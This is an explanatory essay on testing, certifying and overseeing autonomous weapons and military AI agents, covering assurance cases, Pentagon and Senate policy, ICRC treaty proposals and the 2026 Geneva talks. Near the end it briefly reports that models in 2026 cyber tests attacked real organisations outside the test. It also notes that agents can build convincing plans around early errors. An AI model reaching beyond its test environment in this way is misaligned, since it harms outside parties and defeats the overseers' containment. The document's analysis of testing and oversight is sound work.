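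When the evidence is too weak for a claim, the army can make a narrower one. It could approve the vehicle to drive in fog but not to fire, and claim that the vehicle disables its weapon when visibility falls below 300 metres. If the vehicle did this in all of 149 trials in real fog, testers could conclude that it would fail to do so on fewer than 2 per cent of foggy missions. Even if it then attacked a civilian vehicle on 2 per cent of those missions, such attacks would occur on fewer than 0.04 per cent of all foggy missions. The army would not need artificial fog to show this. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if recognition is no worse in the fog that the vehicle fails to detect, so testers should check patchy fog, which is the hardest to measure.

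Assurance cases have failed badly when their writers already believed the conclusion. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Its writers had left many hazards unresolved. A useful precaution is to have a separate team argue from the same evidence that the vehicle is unsafe.

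### When earlier evidence stops applying

If engineers retrain the recognition network to correct the tractor error described earlier, the proof about firing commands still holds because nobody changed that code. The results from the 20,000 pictures and the 149 staged trials no longer count as evidence, and neither do those from the 299 position faults if the vehicle uses the same network to recognise landmarks. Engineers can rerun the pictures on a computer in a few hours, but they have to wait for fog to repeat the staged trials.

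Engineers may reply that the update affects only tractors. Testers can check this by comparing the old and new networks' labels for all the pictures. If the labels have changed only for tractors, some of the earlier evidence may still be relevant. If 400 labels have changed and some are for buses, the reply is wrong.

A new theatre can invalidate the case even if the vehicle is unchanged. In a town where the vehicle meets 20 civilian vehicles per mission instead of two, the limit for recognition rises from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, five times the permitted total. If the enemy there spoofs satellite signals on half of all missions, the limit for position errors also rises to 0.5 per cent. Both calculations assume that the network and the fault detection work as well as before, which would be doubtful with unfamiliar buildings and new kinds of spoofing.

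Evidence can also go out of date without any announced change. Richard and colleagues point out that a system that remembers earlier work does not remain the same test article from week to week. If the example vehicle adds landmarks to its map after each mission, one bad landmark can cause a navigation error months later, even though the software version number has not changed.

Richard and colleagues therefore recommend that an assurance case state when its evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. In the fog case, approval might lapse after any retraining, after a move to a new region, or when more than 1 per cent of camera images are darker or hazier than any in the tests. A named officer would then have to withdraw the vehicle or renew the evidence.

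The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make each official verification of an autonomous weapon valid for three years. That would catch weapons that nobody has looked at for a decade, but three years is a long time for a network that engineers retrain every month. The bill separately requires tests after changes. It would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified, without defining how similar the variant must be, which is a serious gap for neural networks.

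### The case for certification before use

Disagreements about fielding are partly about facts and partly about who should carry the risk while the facts are uncertain. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society in 2019 for "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control", the phrase that many supporters of a ban use. "Meaningful human control" could mean that a person 4,000 miles away launches the weapon, or that a person watches until impact and can call it off. She thinks neither gives much protection, because people make bad decisions when they are under time pressure and have too much information. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to react.

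Certification would have two layers. First, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Second, engineers show that the weapon meets Cummings's standard, which is to identify and engage that target better than a human would. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile meets this standard against well-mapped buildings and bridges. She wrote that weapons relying on machine learning did not meet it for moving targets in unfamiliar surroundings and would not in the near future.

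The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows why both layers matter. An American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates from the Central Intelligence Agency, which had meant to identify a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away, and three journalists died. Only a better check of the target would have prevented the mistake.

Cummings puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and the military services that buy their weapons, who would have to certify them to international standards that do not yet exist. She also wants to end American weapon makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a financial reason to find faults. But the maker and the buyer both want the weapon to pass, so certification would be independent only if someone else wrote the standard and checked the results.

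She admits that her argument has a practical difficulty. Engineers do not know how to test learned systems for every kind of error, so a strict certification requirement could amount to a ban that nobody voted for. She would change her mind if autonomous targeting proved superior to people in changing surroundings, and she thinks armed forces would then have an obligation to use it. The evidence would have to come from trials in which people and machines face the same targets, including rare and confusing ones.

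### The case for fielding early

Project Agincourt is the initiative to build the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk. They also promised that new systems would "not be declared ready on paper". Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the view that an army can learn from soldiers in the field about faults that no range officer would think to test for. Waymo, for example, discovered through driving on real roads that its vehicles had trouble with floods and construction zones.

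Delay can also kill people, so a tester who counts only the accidents that testing might prevent will test for too long. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new counter-drone gun would halve that number. Six more months of testing would then lead to six deaths that the gun could have prevented. If the main danger is that the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, the extra tests save lives on average only if they have a more than 60 per cent chance of preventing such an accident.

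Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 makes this comparison official policy. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an authority does not answer within 30 days, the requester must tell the defense secretary's office. In the corrected memo of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reported. The memo still requires tests before an interim approval, and a delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely.

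An official who refuses approval has to write a signed explanation, but the principles that ExecutiveGov lists do not require one from an official who grants it. This gives officials an incentive to approve, which over time will probably produce more approvals than the evidence justifies. Requiring a short signed statement of the evidence for each approval would correct this with little extra work.

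The argument for fielding a system quickly is also weaker for the example vehicle than for a gun that defends a base. The soldiers at the base who bear the risk of an accident also get the protection. If the vehicle attacks a tractor, the harm falls on a farmer who gained nothing from the vehicle. The army may not even learn from the mistake, because combat records tend to omit harm to civilians.

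Fielding a few vehicles first is a reasonable compromise. If an unintended engagement happens once in 1,000 missions, five vehicles each making one mission a day would cause one about every 200 days, compared with about six a month for the full fleet of 200. But the five vehicles would need about 600 days to complete the 2,995 missions without an unintended engagement that support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

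The US Army's guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous fires by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. But Project Agincourt's October letter gave no start date for operational testing.

Supporters of early fielding should change their minds if the records show that interim approvals lead to more deaths than they prevent, or that faults found in the field stay uncorrected for months. Supporters of longer testing should change theirs if the extra months rarely reveal a serious fault. To check either, the Pentagon would have to record what happens after each approval as carefully as it now records each delay.

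### The comparison with human soldiers

Requiring an autonomous system to be perfect can leave a worse system in place. If frightened, tired crews attack the wrong vehicle in 2 per cent of encounters and a machine would do so in 1 per cent, rejecting the machine means accepting twice as many mistakes. This argument is hard to dismiss, given the 130 human errors that led to the Black Hawk shootdown.

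The Coons-Reed bill would put a form of this comparison into law. A weapon that no human operator continuously monitors could be exempt from the bill's other requirements if the secretary of defense reviews it and finds it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives with continuous human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees in Congress, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

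Comparing a machine's error rate with that of human crews takes more evidence than supporters of the comparison usually admit. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2 and 1 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 2,300 encounters for the crews and another 2,300 for the machine. If the rates were 10 and 5 per cent, about 430 each would be enough. Without results for the crews, testers cannot show that a machine is better than a soldier. Armies could test crews now, in simulators and exercises, and would need the results for training anyway.

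Testers also have to choose which soldiers to compare the machine with. It may do better than a crew at the end of a 20-hour shift and worse than a rested crew with a good radio link. The fair comparison is with whatever the army would otherwise use on that mission, which may be a crew that has time to wait for fog to clear.

A lower error rate can still lead to more harm. Suppose human crews carry out 100 attacks a month with an error rate of 2 per cent, and cheap autonomous vehicles make 1,000 possible with an error rate of 1 per cent. Mistaken attacks rise from two to ten a month. Commanders may judge that the other 990 attacks justify those mistakes, but they cannot defend the machine by its error rate alone. Those who justify the machine by comparing it with human crews should therefore accept greater total harm as evidence against their case. They should also accept evidence that the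 machine does much worse than people in the conditions an enemy would choose.

### The case for prohibition and limits

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike, or the exact time and place, yet the law of war requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, concludes that the commander must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. The commander can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

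The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that prohibits weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It is particularly concerned about machine learning that lets a weapon's behaviour change after activation. It also wants to prohibit weapons that target people directly. The treaty would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of other autonomous weapons, and would allow their use only where there are no civilians and a person can supervise and deactivate them.

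Many existing weapons already work roughly within these limits. Most defensive guns on ships fire at missiles, under supervision, in places with few civilians. The example vehicle would satisfy the rule on targets because a tank is a military objective by its nature. It would fail the rule on supervision because the enemy jams its radio link, and the rule on civilians because there are tractors in the box.

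Targets that are military only because of how they are used are harder to identify. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning and give it back in the afternoon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives this as a reason to restrict autonomous weapons to objects such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A classifier that recognises the bus perfectly does not solve the problem, because the bus looks the same both times.

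A statistician testing a weapon is satisfied if its average rate of mistakes is low enough, while the ICRC wants a commander to be able to foresee what the weapon may do in a particular place. A weapon could have a very low average rate and still be unpredictable if nobody could say which mistakes it would make. But a ban on unpredictable weapons also needs testers, because someone has to decide how predictable a weapon must be. The draft rules that the ICRC supports call for identification and engagement functions that are "adequately" predictable and reliable, which leaves open how much is enough, as does the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence".

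Governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, but a laser built to blind people is easier to define than an autonomous weapon. A software setting could change the example vehicle from a supervised weapon to an unsupervised one, and an inspector looking at it from outside could not tell which it was. States that oppose a treaty can reasonably worry that a rival will sign it and change the setting. Supporters can reply that countries already obey rules on conduct in war that nobody can check from outside.

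The ICRC's objection to unpredictability would no longer apply to a weapon if trials showed that commanders could predict what it would do in each kind of place. The objection to targeting people would be harder to remove, because a system would have to recognise people who were surrendering, wounded or sick in combat, and the ICRC would still fear that police forces or armed groups would get the weapon.

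Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, has also argued that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity and leaves nobody properly accountable. The objection about dignity does not depend on how often the machine makes mistakes. Better records could help with accountability, because investigators could trace a mistake to the person who approved the vehicle for use in fog. For supporters of autonomous weapons, the most persuasive evidence for a ban would be repeated accidents that full investigations could not explain.

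### The outcome in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its seventh review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC had asked countries to negotiate a treaty, but they did not agree to do so.

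The mandate uses "develop" because several delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A Human Rights Watch official complained that the agreement did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement and noted that a binding treaty was still possible.

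Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The committee can pass a resolution by majority, but the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant.

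The draft that the experts discussed in August would require tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. If those passages stay in the final text, a state would need test results for fog and for towns as well as for clear weather. National rules such as the Pentagon's directive will probably remain the main source of testing requirements until at least 2028.

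### Whether generative AI can be certified for weapons

Generative AI produces text, plans or images in response to instructions. Its errors include hallucinations, which are false statements or detections presented as fact. In a 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings argued that hallucinations make generative AI too unreliable to control weapons, and that governments should prohibit this use.

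Some error figures in this debate come from models of the generation of GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and they are not valid estimates for a model in late 2026. Anyone who cites an old figure should repeat the test on the model the army intends to use. Even then, a better score on a public test would not be enough evidence. If a headquarters used a model for 5,000 target nominations a month, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce about five wrong nominations a month. Showing that the error rate is no higher than that would take about 3,000 independent nominations without an error, in conditions like those of the war.

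Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a similar view of reliability in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. It refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the best current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and said a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

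A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than outsiders do, and Anthropic gave this warning even though it lost some government business by doing so. But it also has a commercial reputation for caution to protect. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should decide on lawful uses. However, that argument is about authority, and a use being lawful is no evidence that the model works. Both sides could accept a test on the intended task, with a pass mark they agreed on beforehand.

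Testing becomes much harder when the model is part of an agent, a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, tools and sources. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to assess how far such promises can be kept. They found eight assumptions behind the usual methods and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

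Some assumptions behind testing may not hold for agents. Testers cannot fully specify an agent's inputs, because the agent chooses which databases to search. Repeated trials may not reveal how much its behaviour varies, because each output becomes the next input and small variations can grow. If each of 50 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and a single error spoils the result, the agent succeeds only about 61 per cent of the time. An agent that checks its own work may do better, but it may also build on an early mistake and produce a detailed, convincing plan around it.

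Combining agents adds faults that testing each agent separately would not reveal. For example, one agent might plan a supply route through a village while another plans artillery fire on the same village an hour later. Each plan could pass its own test. Testers would have to run the agents together, with the officers who use them, and vary the timing.

Richard and colleagues think that broad claims about such systems lack support, but they do not conclude that certification is impossible. They think narrower claims could become supportable as methods mature, including claims about a limited mission, about hard constraints that ordinary software enforces while the agent runs, and about how much the results differ between runs. Their paper reviews methods and does not report an experiment on a working command system. It also leaves out single-answer generative models and does not assess whether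 people can supervise agents well, although human supervision is one of the main safeguards the Pentagon relies on.

Whether generative AI can be certified therefore depends on the task. Suppose a model turns a commander's spoken order into a box on the example vehicle's map. Ordinary code can check that the box is 2 km wide and inside the approved area, and the commander can look at it before the vehicle leaves. Testers could try 3,000 orders in different accents and with background noise. If the same model had to decide which people in the box were combatants, nobody could write a rule for checking its answer. Armies currently have no good basis for certifying that second use, and a better model alone would not provide one.

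Containment failures are another problem for test teams. Richard and colleagues cite failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which models in cyber tests attacked real organisations outside the test. A team that evaluates an agent connected to weapons has to make sure the agent cannot reach a live weapon.

### Who judges the evidence

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to end its contractor support and shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The department said that the office duplicated work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services' own agencies still run tests, but DOT&E checks their plans and data, and with about half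 the staff it will have to check fewer programmes or check each one less thoroughly.

The Coons-Reed bill, proposed in June 2026, would give the smaller DOT&E the added duty of making sure that covered autonomous weapons and AI systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, whichever purchasing route a programme used. This would close an important gap, because programmes that buy prototypes quickly can otherwise avoid the office's oversight. But 46 people could not do this properly for hundreds of AI projects, so Congress would also have to restore staff.

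The bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, so its testing requirement does not apply to them. Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes appear to fall under this exemption, although they have the worst documented record of mistaken attacks. The Pentagon's own rules would still require testing them, but a defense secretary can change those rules without Congress.

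Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would verify weapons both before development and before fielding, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so the official who accepted the test plan would also judge the results. The current directive divides the decision among three officials and replaces one of them for fielding. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress until 2037, which would give outsiders some chance to notice if the new arrangement goes wrong.

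Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a robotics command with its own budget, career fields and operational test authority. In early October, the section was only in the Senate's version of the bill, according to the National Law Review. According to the same article, a joint task force for autonomous warfare is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment together.

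A command's own testers would know the equipment, work beside the soldiers who use it, and retest an update in days. The army, navy and air force already have operational test agencies, so the arrangement is not unusual. The danger is that a commander whose success depends on fielding many systems quickly would also control the testers' budgets and promotions. The Patriot exercises showed that a fault found by testers can go unrepaired when nobody outside has the power to insist on a repair.

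The command's final powers were still undecided in early December. West and Strasiser plan to discuss them with Congress by 31 December 2026, but they wrote in a 30 November memo that the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation, as Vincent reported. Some arrangements could therefore take effect without a vote. A command that tests its own weapons would be easier to trust if its testers sent their raw data to DOT&E, set pass marks before each trial, and could report a failure to Congress without the commander's permission.
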